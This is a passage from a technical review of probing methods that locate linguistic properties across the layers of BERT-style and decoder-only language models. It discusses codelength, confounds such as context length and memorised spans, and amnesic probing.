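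Researchers who keep scalar mixing can normalise each layer's vectors before mixing them. This removes the effect of vector length, but the weights remain hard to interpret because neighbouring layers are so similar. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so layers 10 and 11, for example, often hold nearly the same vector. Moving weight from one to the other then barely changes the probe's input, so how the weight is split between them may depend on the random seed.

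The problem is likely to be worse in some current models. Li and Subramani report that activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They also counted the principal components (the directions along which vectors vary most) needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. One is enough in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 of its 4,096. Raw mixing weights from Qwen and Llama would therefore be almost impossible to compare.

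### Compression at each layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Because of the problem with length, Fayyaz and colleagues located information by computing an online code for each layer separately instead of using mixing weights. They compared BERT and XLNet with ELECTRA, which learns to detect words that a second, smaller network has replaced. All three models have 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so differences in size don't affect the comparison. The table gives the compression at each model's best layer. The F1 scores come from a probe on a mixture of all layers.

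| Task | BERT, compression | XLNet, compression | ELECTRA, compression | BERT, F1 | XLNet, F1 | ELECTRA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 | 14.13 | 16.15 | 94.18 | 93.93 | 94.77 |
| Entities | 16.87 | 15.46 | 16.88 | 95.61 | 95.51 | 96.07 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 | 13.32 | 14.44 | 90.91 | 90.56 | 91.69 |
| Coreference | 4.58 | 3.97 | 5.88 | 91.17 | 91.34 | 92.94 |
| Relations | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.37 | 80.63 | 82.07 | 82.41 |

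ELECTRA leads on every task, though only negligibly on entities. Its clearest advantage is on coreference, where it needs 22 per cent fewer bits than BERT. XLNet has the lowest compression throughout, yet its F1 is higher than BERT's on coreference and relations. This may be partly because the F1 probe can combine layers through scalar mixing, while the codelength probe uses only one. Scalar mixing would help XLNet more if it spreads the relevant information over several layers.

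In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression starts low, rises towards the middle layers and falls again before the last. The peak comes earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict specific words, so their last layers may turn contextual vectors back into representations closer to word identity. ELECTRA is trained to classify whether each word fits its context, which requires contextual information even in the last layer. This explanation is reasonable for ELECTRA, but it doesn't explain why XLNet's peak comes before BERT's, since both models predict words at the last layer.

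When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the centre of compression usually moved to earlier layers. They attribute this to the last layers losing linguistic information as they adapt to the new task. XLNet changed considerably and ELECTRA only slightly. A profile measured on a pretrained model may therefore not describe its fine-tuned version.

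### Why a centre of gravity flattens a compression profile

To summarise each profile in one number, Fayyaz and colleagues put compression in place of the mixing weights:

centre of compression = Σ_ℓ ℓ c_ℓ / Σ_ℓ c_ℓ

where c_ℓ is the compression at layer ℓ. Mixing weights can be close to zero, but compression is rarely below 1 and often high even at layer 0. Every layer therefore pulls the average towards the middle of the model. With compressions of 5, 5 and 10 at layers 0 to 2, the centre is (0·5 + 1·5 + 2·10)/20 = 1.25, although the peak is at layer 2. Three equal values would give 1.

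The effect is stronger in deeper models. If compression is 10 at every layer of a 12-layer model except layer 3, where it is 15, the centre is 5.89. If the exception is layer 9 instead, the centre is 6.11. Moving the peak by half the depth of the model moves the centre by less than a quarter of a layer. Small differences between centres can therefore reflect large differences between profiles, and tasks with nearly the same centre may peak at different layers.

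Subtracting the layer 0 value from every layer before computing the centre helps. In the three-layer example, this leaves gains of 0, 0 and 5, whose centre is 2. However, a narrow peak and a broad plateau around the same layer can still have the same centre, and a layer that does worse than layer 0 gets a negative weight. Showing the full profile avoids these problems and takes only a small plot.

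### Current decoder-only models

Whether BERT's pattern carries over to the decoder-only models that now dominate depends on the property. In the 25 models Li and Subramani tested, which include Pythia, OLMo-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, linear probes predicted inflection with 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every layer, so there was no real peak. Lexeme accuracy was highest in layers 0 to 2 and then declined, gently in Pythia-6.9B and steeply in the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, where it fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Among the languages, Turkish had the steepest decline, from 0.95 to 0.25.

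The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the models had similar profiles. Both patterns also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2. Lexeme accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined, while inflection accuracy stayed high. These results provide little evidence about the upper part of BERT's supposed pipeline, because identifying a word's lexeme or inflection doesn't require the model to relate words to each other.

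For syntax, several recent studies use a structural probe, which tests whether the vectors encode the dependency tree itself. It learns a matrix B and measures the distance between words u and v as

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

Training brings this distance as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in the tree. Unlike edge probing, the method doesn't give the probe the correct pairs. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies the same probe at successive points in six models, up to about two per layer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) treats layer 16 as the best layer for encoding dependency structure in BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The first six rows of the table come from the 2026 paper and the last three from the 2025 one.

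| Model | Type | Layers | Best point | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 12 | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 12 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 22 | 30 of 46 | 65% |
| RoBERTa-Shuffle | Encoder | 12 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 12 | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| GPT-J-6B | Decoder | 28 | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 24 | Layer 16 | 67% |
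| Mistral-7B | Decoder | 32 | Layer 16 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | Decoder | 32 | Layer 16 | 50% |

Every model's best layer for syntax lies between the first and the last, so the middle-layer peak recurs. The encoders peak at 62 to 69 per cent of the depth and the decoders at 28 to 62 per cent, with the three larger decoders peaking earlier than any encoder. GPT-J's early peak can't be attributed to size alone, because GPT-J also differs from GPT-2 in how it encodes word positions and in running attention and the feed-forward network in parallel.

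RoBERTa-Shuffle was trained on sentences with their words in random order, yet its probing results peak at the same layer as DeBERTa's. The location of a peak is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned syntax, and the peak's height above a baseline is better evidence.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar result without training a classifier. It measures how similar a model's vectors are for sentences that share syntax but not meaning, and for sentences that share meaning. In DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, similarity is highest in the inner layers. Similarity between sentences that share meaning peaks much earlier in Gemma than in the other two models, then falls to a deep minimum that the others don't have. Such a large difference between three models of the same general type suggests that meaning does not simply come after syntax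 at a fixed depth.

There is less evidence about the order in which semantic properties appear. *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that predict whether the object named in a very short text, such as "An apple", has a given property, such as being edible. Properties of single items were easiest to predict in layers 2 to 7. Prediction of relations peaked twice in the 80-layer models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. Simple meanings came before relational ones, which fits a progression, but all of these peaks were in the first 41 per cent of the layers. Word meaning was also available very early, which does not fit a strict sequence from syntax to semantics. Texts of a few words may not need many layers, so longer sentences could give later peaks.

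*Where meaning lives* (2026) cautions that the apparent location of a feature may change with the method used to extract the vectors. It probes ten encoders and decoders, including Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, for psycholinguistic features, which are human ratings of words on scales such as concreteness. A vector for a word on its own and a vector for the same word in a sentence are different inputs, so there is no reason to expect both to give the same profile across layers.

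The middle-layer peak for syntax is reasonably well supported in decoder-only models, but the full order of tasks is not. None of these studies runs the whole edge probing suite on every layer of a current model, with or without measuring codelengths. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on the final layer when edge probing Llama-3-8B, and results from that layer alone cannot show a middle-layer peak.

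### Comparing models of different depth and width

Relative depth, ℓ/M, is the natural scale for comparing models with different numbers of layers. For example, layer 16 is two thirds of the way through BERT-large but halfway through Llama-2-7B. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) uses relative depth to plot syntactic probes on Qwen3 models of several sizes. The scale's resolution varies, since one layer is 8 per cent of a 12-layer model and about 1 per cent of an 80-layer one. The evidence that the same processing stretches over more layers in a deeper model also comes from two BERT models. Large models might instead do the same work in a similar number of layers and use the rest for something else, so it makes sense to give layer numbers alongside the percentages.

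The length of the activation vectors matters even when each layer has its own probe, because a given learning rate or weight penalty suits some scales better than others. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a good method, which is to average the subword vectors of each word, standardise the activations to zero mean and unit variance, and train a structural probe at every layer with the same learning rate and a projection to 64 dimensions. The mean and variance should be computed separately for each layer, using only the training data.

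A fixed projection size doesn't fully equalise the probes. Projecting to 64 dimensions takes about 49,000 weights for a 768-dimensional model and 262,000 for a 4,096-dimensional one. Edge probing projects to 256 dimensions, which makes both numbers four times as large. The wider model's probe has more weights to learn, which can lengthen an online code even if both models encode the property equally clearly. The loss on each portion of the data helps to detect this effect. If the wider model does worse on the small early portions and better on the large late ones, width is a likely reason, and the total codelength alone would be misleading.

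Each model needs its own layer 0 as a baseline because models differ in their tokenizers and word vectors. Models can then be compared by how many bits each layer saves relative to layer 0 on the same labelled examples. A randomly initialised copy of each model provides a second baseline with the same depth and width.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours deep models, because with more layers there is a greater chance that one scores high by luck. If every layer were equally good and the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of 13 scores would exceed the true value by about 0.8 points on average, and the highest of 81 by about 1.2. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Choosing the layer on development data and scoring it on test data easily avoids this bias.

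Several seeds are essential because probe accuracy can vary between them. In the main results of *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the best syntactic probe accuracy for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B was 0.604, but over three seeds it was 0.569 ± 0.064. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.660 ± 0.052, so the two ranges overlap. Llama-3.2-1B changed more, and in the opposite direction, falling from 0.812 in the base version to 0.625 after instruction tuning. Li and Subramani found similar profiles before and after instruction tuning, but they probed for inflection and lexemes. The drop in Llama is a good reason not to mix base and tuned models when comparing model families.

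Reporting a range of layers is often more accurate than reporting a single peak. Suppose a 32-layer model has its shortest code at layer 15, but the codelengths of layers 12 to 19 all lie within the spread between seeds. The property is then easiest to extract somewhere between 38 and 59 per cent of the depth. A 12-layer model with its shortest code at layer 6, or 50 per cent of the depth, falls within that range, so the comparison shows no difference between the two models in this respect.

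## What can distort an edge probing result

Edge probing tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, as well as in the property they label. Most entity names are only a few words long, while a pronoun can be twenty words away from the name it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will seem to emerge in later layers even if coreference itself doesn't require much depth. Differences like this can produce a clear order of tasks across layers that has little to do with syntax or meaning.

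### Context length

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this explanation on BERT-base with seven edge probing tasks. They define context length as the minimum number of tokens a model must process to predict a label, and measure it as the distance between the first and last tokens of the spans. This distance is 3 for "Disney" (token 4) and "it" (token 7) in the earlier example, and 0 for a one-word entity.

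In one experiment, the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as the maximum example length was increased step by step, starting from short examples only. A corpus with longer sentences could therefore make these tasks appear to be resolved in later layers, even if the model is the same.

They sorted the test examples into ranges of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more tokens. In every range, entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies. But if all the dependencies in a test set are at least 9 tokens long and all the entities fall in the 3–5 range, dependencies have the higher expected layer. The following example, with invented numbers and only two ranges, shows how this happens.

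| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 70% | 4.1 |
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |

At each length, dependencies appear one layer earlier than the task they are compared with. Averaged over all lengths, they appear 0.8 layers later, because most dependencies are long and longer examples tend to appear in later layers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

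Slobodkin and colleagues propose two controls. The natural direct effect gives both tasks the same mix of lengths:

NDE = Σ_c [E(c, task 2) − E(c, task 1)] · P(c | task 1)

Here c is a range of lengths, E is the expected layer within that range, and P is the share of task 1's examples that fall in it. With entities as task 1, the invented numbers give 0.9·(2 − 3) + 0.1·(5 − 6) = −1, so dependencies are one layer earlier. In the real data, this adjustment increased the difference between one pair of tasks more than fiftyfold, a change of 1.24 layers, and reduced another by 86 per cent, or 0.73 layers. It also reversed the order of some pairs.

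The adjustment differs slightly from rerunning the experiment on a length-matched test set. The adjustment weights each range by its number of examples, while the expected layer of a pooled test set also gives more weight to ranges where the probe gains more from the contextual layers.

The other control, the controlled effect, reports the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues used these figures to calculate how far each task's expected layer could move if its mix of lengths changed, and found 196 possible orders of the seven tasks. One such order is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles.

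Seven tasks can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so the 196 orders are about 4 per cent of those possible. The count also allows each task to have its own extreme mix of lengths, which an ordinary corpus would not have. The count is good evidence that the tasks alone do not determine the order, but it doesn't mean that the order on standard datasets is arbitrary. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original results on those datasets and dispute only their interpretation.

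If the expected layer changes when the longest examples are left out, that is a sign of this problem. Plotting the expected layer for each range is an easy check, because the probes can train on all the data and only the test set has to be split. But the ranges can't be too narrow. Three tokens was the smallest width that kept at least 1 per cent of the examples in every range.

### Distance and word choice in newer tests

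Distance also affects probing results for models other than BERT and measures other than expected layers. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests structural probes on 80,000 generated sentences, including ones like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points.

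Structural probes also made mistakes on simple sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", where they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". The paper suggests that this is partly because most links in the training corpus join neighbouring words. The probes still recovered syntax far better than distances between the raw vectors did. An edge probing classifier is given the correct pair of words, so it can't choose the wrong noun, but it learns from similarly unbalanced data.

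A single score can also hide large differences between grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* scores 42 relations separately and finds that three properties explain 74 per cent of the variation in their scores for BERT-base: the average distance between the two words (on a log scale), the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words. In the fitted model, doubling a relation's typical distance lowers its score by about 17 percentage points if the other two properties stay the same. More diverse head words also lower the score.

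Links to adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", are about as common as links to passive auxiliaries but score far lower, so frequency doesn't explain the differences between relations. The deeper layers were also better at recovering long links, which fits the idea that context length explains expected layers. Scoring each relation separately is therefore a useful check on any overall result for dependencies, though this analysis covers only English and used one probe for each point in the model.

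### The choice of annotation scheme

Linguists disagree about how to label the same sentence. For semantic roles, PropBank uses numbered labels such as Arg0 and Arg1. VerbNet uses about 30 named roles, such as Agent, across all verbs. FrameNet defines roles for each kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller in a purchase.

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT for all three schemes on the same text, so that only the labels differed. Their data had about 23,900 labelled roles in English and 5,500 in German. They used a linear probe on the first subword of each word and learned separate mixing weights for the verb and its argument. The accuracies are the best achieved on the development data.

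| Scheme | Labels, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 10 | 96 | 71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 29 | 94 | 73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 300 | 92 | 59 |

For arguments, the probes in all three schemes relied mostly on the layers that a dependency probe uses. For verbs, the English PropBank probe used the same layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, where information about word identity is concentrated. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this difference to the design of the schemes. VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning or behaviour and define roles through these groups, so a probe has to identify the verb's group.

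German PropBank supports their explanation. Its labels look like those of English PropBank, but its probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. The German annotations come from a corpus originally labelled with FrameNet roles, and the numbered labels are consistent only within each group of verbs. Datasets with the same name and label format can therefore test different things.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych detect such differences by comparing a probe's mixing weights with those of simple anchor tasks, such as identifying a word's dictionary form or part of speech. If the weights for a semantic task closely resemble those for the dictionary-form task, the semantic labels probably depend heavily on the choice of word. Mixing weights are hard to interpret, so if the same text has been labeled under two schemes, plotting each layer's codelength under both would be a stronger check.

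Differences between annotation schemes are harder to avoid in multilingual work. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) uses one label set for discourse relations, such as cause or contrast between two passages, across languages. This makes scores easier to compare but risks merging distinctions that matter in one of the original schemes. The paper also gives rare labels more weight during training. This is reasonable for classification, but a weighted loss is not a codelength, and a probe that overpredicts rare labels needs more bits to encode the correct labels.

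Some studies label their data with software rather than human annotators. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the language-processing library spaCy and reduces its 45 dependency labels to seven groups. A probe trained on such labels learns the software's mistakes along with the grammar, so it is worth checking a sample of the labels by hand.

### Repeated spans in the test data

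Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, searched 17 datasets covering ten tasks for test examples that a probe could label from memory. Under their main rule, an example is memorisable if its span appears in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test set without using context.

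They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on the top layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later model with a similar design, and on randomly initialised copies of both. They then removed the memorisable examples from the test sets and scored the same probes again. The table gives BERT's results with the hidden-layer probe. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

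| Task | Removed | BERT, full → filtered | Random, full → filtered | BERT's lead, full → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 97.3 → 83.0 | 79.9 → 28.0 | 17.4 → 55.0 |
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 | 14.2 → 35.5 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 → 84.6 | 59.7 → 38.5 | 29.6 → 46.0 |
| Constituents | 45% | 79.0 → 70.6 | 60.4 → 49.0 | 18.6 → 21.6 |
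| Dependency labels (English Web Treebank) | 38% | 86.4 → 80.6 | 58.1 → 42.4 | 28.3 → 38.1 |
| Semantic roles | 32% | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 | 24.8 → 29.2 |
| Relations | 3% | 65.5 → 65.0 | 26.1 → 26.0 | 39.5 → 39.0 |
| Dependency detection (English Web Treebank) | 42% | 83.7 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 72.7 | 7.4 → 6.6 |

The pretrained model's lead over the random encoder usually grows, especially for part of speech, where almost every test word is memorisable. It barely changes for relations, which have few repeated spans, and shrinks slightly for dependency detection, where the probe decides whether two words are linked. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained ones.

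The memorisable shares do not quite fit the stated rule. If 97 per cent of Penn Treebank test words had only one tag in training, a probe that could identify each word could tag nearly all of them correctly. Yet Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's context-free vectors reached only 93.7 per cent on the same test set. The 97 per cent figure looks more like the share of test words that appeared in training at least once with the correct tag. If so, the filtered test set consists of words that never appeared in training and words that appeared only with other tags. A probe that had memorised the training tags would always get the second group wrong, so the filtered scores probably exaggerate BERT's advantage. They also rest on only about 1,600 words.

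Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test data largely explain why random encoders can match pretrained ones. Their experiment is a weak test of that claim, because their random encoders already performed much worse than the pretrained ones on the full test sets. These encoders had random word vectors as well as random layers. In earlier experiments, a random version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors came much closer to the original.

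Class imbalance was another problem for coreference. In the OntoNotes test set, 78 per cent of the pairs are negative, and several probes scored higher after the filtering than before. Once Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two classes, accuracy fell as expected, and the random encoders lost more than the pretrained ones. The class frequencies are worth checking when a score rises on data that should be harder.

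The simplest guard against memorisation is to report separate scores for spans that appear in the training data and spans that don't. Matched examples can also rule out shortcuts based on surface patterns. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) probes for a construction with a repeated noun, as in "day to day". The negative examples include similar noun–"to"–noun sequences without this meaning, and real instances with their words reordered. A probe that relied only on "to" between two nouns would misclassify the similar sequences. The BERT probes distinguished both kinds from the real construction, and rejected the reordered versions most reliably at layer 9.

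### The case against a pipeline in BERT

Niu and colleagues reanalysed two published claims that BERT handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. Jawahar and colleagues had made one of these claims in 2019, based on ten sentence-level tasks. For those tasks, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed level (surface, syntax or meaning) was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. It fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Surface features do come earlier, but the data hardly separate syntax from meaning. Differences in accuracy between layers can also be tiny. Layers 6 and 11, for example, differed by only 0.3 points in predicting tense.

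How closely edge probing results for BERT-large match the pipeline order depends on the summary statistic. Across eight tasks, the pipeline order correlates weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.32) and very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.93). But it correlates almost as strongly with how unevenly the gains are distributed over the layers (r = −0.87), so the supposedly later tasks also tend to have more spread-out gains.

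Spreading gains over more layers raises the expected layer by itself. In a 24-layer model, a task that gains equally at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task that gains equally at layers 1 to 4 and nowhere else has an expected layer of 2.5. The first task would appear to be handled much later, even though nothing about it is specific to the upper layers. In BERT-large, the largest gain for every task came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came at layer 1. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the model, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

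They also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers only indicate order. This objection seems too strict, since a layer number also counts the processing steps a vector has gone through, and it is less serious than their point about spread.

The paper's own probe, GridLoc, learns attention weights over both tokens and layers, and these weights can differ from sentence to sentence. Over 20 random seeds, the rank correlation between a task's top layer and its level was 0.50, and 0.13 without the surface tasks. The paper counts each of a run's 30 training epochs as a separate result, giving 600 results per task. Epochs from the same run are not independent, so the evidence for each task is closer to 20 independent results than 600.

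GridLoc's layer weights were also unstable. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the most heavily weighted layer varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. The token weights were steadier and easier to explain. For example, the probe attended to the verb when predicting tense. The exception was predicting the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree, where the probe on average focused on prepositions at about layer 3 and nouns at about layer 7. Both are parts of speech, which a strict pipeline would handle at the same stage.

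Defenders of the pipeline reading can reply that the strong correlation for expected layer is real and that Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the underlying results. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also found a broadly similar order in multilingual BERT for English and German. Within semantic role labelling, they found information about the verb in lower layers than information about its arguments, which resembles how older software divided the task.

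Jawahar and colleagues' "semantic" tasks include identifying tense and the subject's number, which are arguably grammatical properties, as Niu and colleagues accept. If they are grammatical, the overlap between syntactic and semantic tasks is little evidence about coreference or semantic roles.

Tenney and colleagues wrote that BERT often adjusts the pipeline dynamically, so variation between sentences doesn't contradict their claim. But allowing for this variation weakens the claim, because if the order can change from one sentence to the next, the pipeline holds only on average, and the average depends on the mix of examples in the test set. The order of expected layers is repeatable on the standard datasets, but that doesn't establish that BERT works in stages.

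Researchers have also questioned the order in newer models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which uses edge probing to study analogies, cites Niu and colleagues. It also cites He and colleagues, who found in 2024 that grammatical features are spread throughout GPT-2's layers and vary with sentence complexity.

### Sampling error and the point where the vector is read

A layer number can look precise but be very uncertain. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* estimates two boundaries between groups of layers and repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data (the bootstrap). For the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, the 95 per cent interval for the lower boundary runs from layer 3 to layer 62, about three quarters of the model. For Qwen1.5-14B, the interval contains only layer 2. A narrow interval suggests that sampling error is small, but it doesn't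 rule out errors that affect every resample, such as poor labels.

"Layer 16" is also ambiguous, because researchers can read vectors at several points in a transformer layer. They usually choose the residual stream, the running vector to which attention and the feed-forward network add their outputs. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares the residual stream with other points in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on a multilingual benchmark.

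Reading the output of the second normalisation step in the layer at 60 per cent of the model's depth gave better results than reading the final layer's residual stream in 21 of 24 tasks, and in 78 per cent of the 216 combinations of model and task. The improvement combines the effects of depth and reading point, and the benchmark is not an edge probing suite. The result is still a reason to name the exact reading point and keep it the same throughout a comparison.

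### Languages with little training text

An English test set cannot reveal problems that affect only other languages. Aduah and Meyer probed seven multilingual models in six African languages. Part-of-speech selectivity was positive at every layer for five of the languages, but not for Igbo. They attribute this to the scarcity of Igbo and related languages in the training text. Earlier work supports this explanation, since fine-tuned taggers were also less accurate on Igbo.

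Aduah and Meyer found that some layers did worse than an untrained recurrent network at classifying Luganda news articles by topic. They could not explain this, though they suspect a lack of data. A peak in layer-by-layer scores like these could easily be noise, so researchers need to run the untrained network as a baseline for each language before comparing layers.

The strong effect of distance on grammatical relations was found in English, where word order is strict, and could be weaker in languages with freer word order.

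### Which errors carry over to codelength

Codelength reduces some of these problems. It penalises slow memorisation and, on ELMo, ranked the layers more consistently across seeds than accuracy did.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra question whether probing needs codelength at all. They point out that the classical formula for the number of bits needed to encode a simple model, (k/2) log n, gives the same value whichever vectors the probe receives. But the total codelength also includes the bits needed to encode the labels, and that number does depend on the vectors. Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not compute any codelengths, and they say their paper is not a general criticism of the method.

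The dataset affects the result whichever score is used. A short code means that the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, but a shortcut in the dataset can make them easy to predict. Suppose a task has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and one keyword near the span gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Once a probe has learned this, each label takes about 0.29 bits. All the labels together take roughly 2,900 bits, plus a small number more for learning the rule, which is a compression of about 3.5. The probe would achieve this even if the vectors recorded only whether the keyword was present.

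A probe can also achieve a short code by memorising words, if they recur often. It has to learn each word's label only once, so the average number of bits per label falls as the corpus grows. At ELMo's layer 0, the online code compressed even Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary control tags by a factor of about 17.

Compression also depends on the number of labels, so a higher score for FrameNet's 189 labels than for PropBank's five would not mean that FrameNet roles are easier to extract. Context length also affects compression, because a label that depends on distant words may take more bits to encode.

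The online code makes some of these problems easier to examine because its length is a sum over individual labels. A researcher can save the bits for each label and total them separately by context length, grammatical relation, annotation source, or whether the span appeared in an earlier portion of the data. If a layer's advantage disappears on the new spans, it probably came from recognising words.

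Subtracting layer 0's codelength removes much of the benefit of recognising the words inside the span, but not the benefit of shortcuts based on neighbouring words. The bag-of-words baseline is a better check for these shortcuts, as long as its codelength comes from the same portions of the data.

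## Whether the model uses what a probe extracts

A codelength and an edge probing F1 score both depend on the vectors, the labels and the probe. Voita and Titov describe codelength as reflecting the strength of the regularity in the representations with respect to the labels. Neither measure depends on what the model does after computing the vectors, so a label can be easy to read from a layer even if no later layer uses it.

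### A feature that is present but unused

Suppose a small model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and its last layer outputs two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The second, h₂, is 1 if the sentence contains a comma and −1 if it doesn't. The model computes the score 3h₁ + 0h₂ and picks the singular verb when the score is positive.

A linear probe can detect commas perfectly from h₂. If half of 10,000 sentences contain a comma, the uniform code takes 10,000 bits, while the online code takes only the few bits needed to learn one weight, plus the bits for the first portion. But setting h₂ to zero in every sentence would not change any verb the model outputs.

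Trained networks can encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a recurrent network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, a or b. Half of the training strings, chosen at random, also contained the letter c, so its presence had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task just as well, but probes detected the c less accurately from their vectors, so spare capacity may be part of the explanation.

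They found a similar result on real text, using sentence pairs from the inference task MNLI. They trained networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks classify the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples with mixed tenses. Tense probes on one of the recurrent networks scored 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training; chance is 50 per cent. Across four kinds of network and three properties (tense, subject number and object number), holding the property constant in training never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

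The control was imperfect because the software that sorted the sentences by tense agreed with the original probing labels only 89 per cent of the time. Much of the tense information also came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy for the same design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But accuracy was still nearly the same with and without the control, so the main conclusion holds for these networks, none of which was a transformer.

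### Removing a property from BERT

If a model relies on a property, removing that property should make the model worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT's word predictions.

They start with a linear probe for the property. If the probe has a single weight vector w, they remove the part of each representation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

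For example, if w = (1, 0), the projection turns h = (3, 4) into (0, 4). A probe with several labels has one weight vector per label, and the projection removes all of these directions. The old probe then gives every token the same score, but a new one may find the property in the remaining directions. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore keeps training new probes and removing their directions until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the projected vectors.

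Removing any directions can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the table, BERT's input includes the word it has to predict, and its accuracy before any removal is about 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
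| Dependencies | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is extractable but apparently unused. Probes find them far more often than guessing would, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. When BERT has to predict a hidden word, which is closer to how it was trained, removing phrase ends lowers accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowers it to 57.3%. This small drop suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase ends in that setting.

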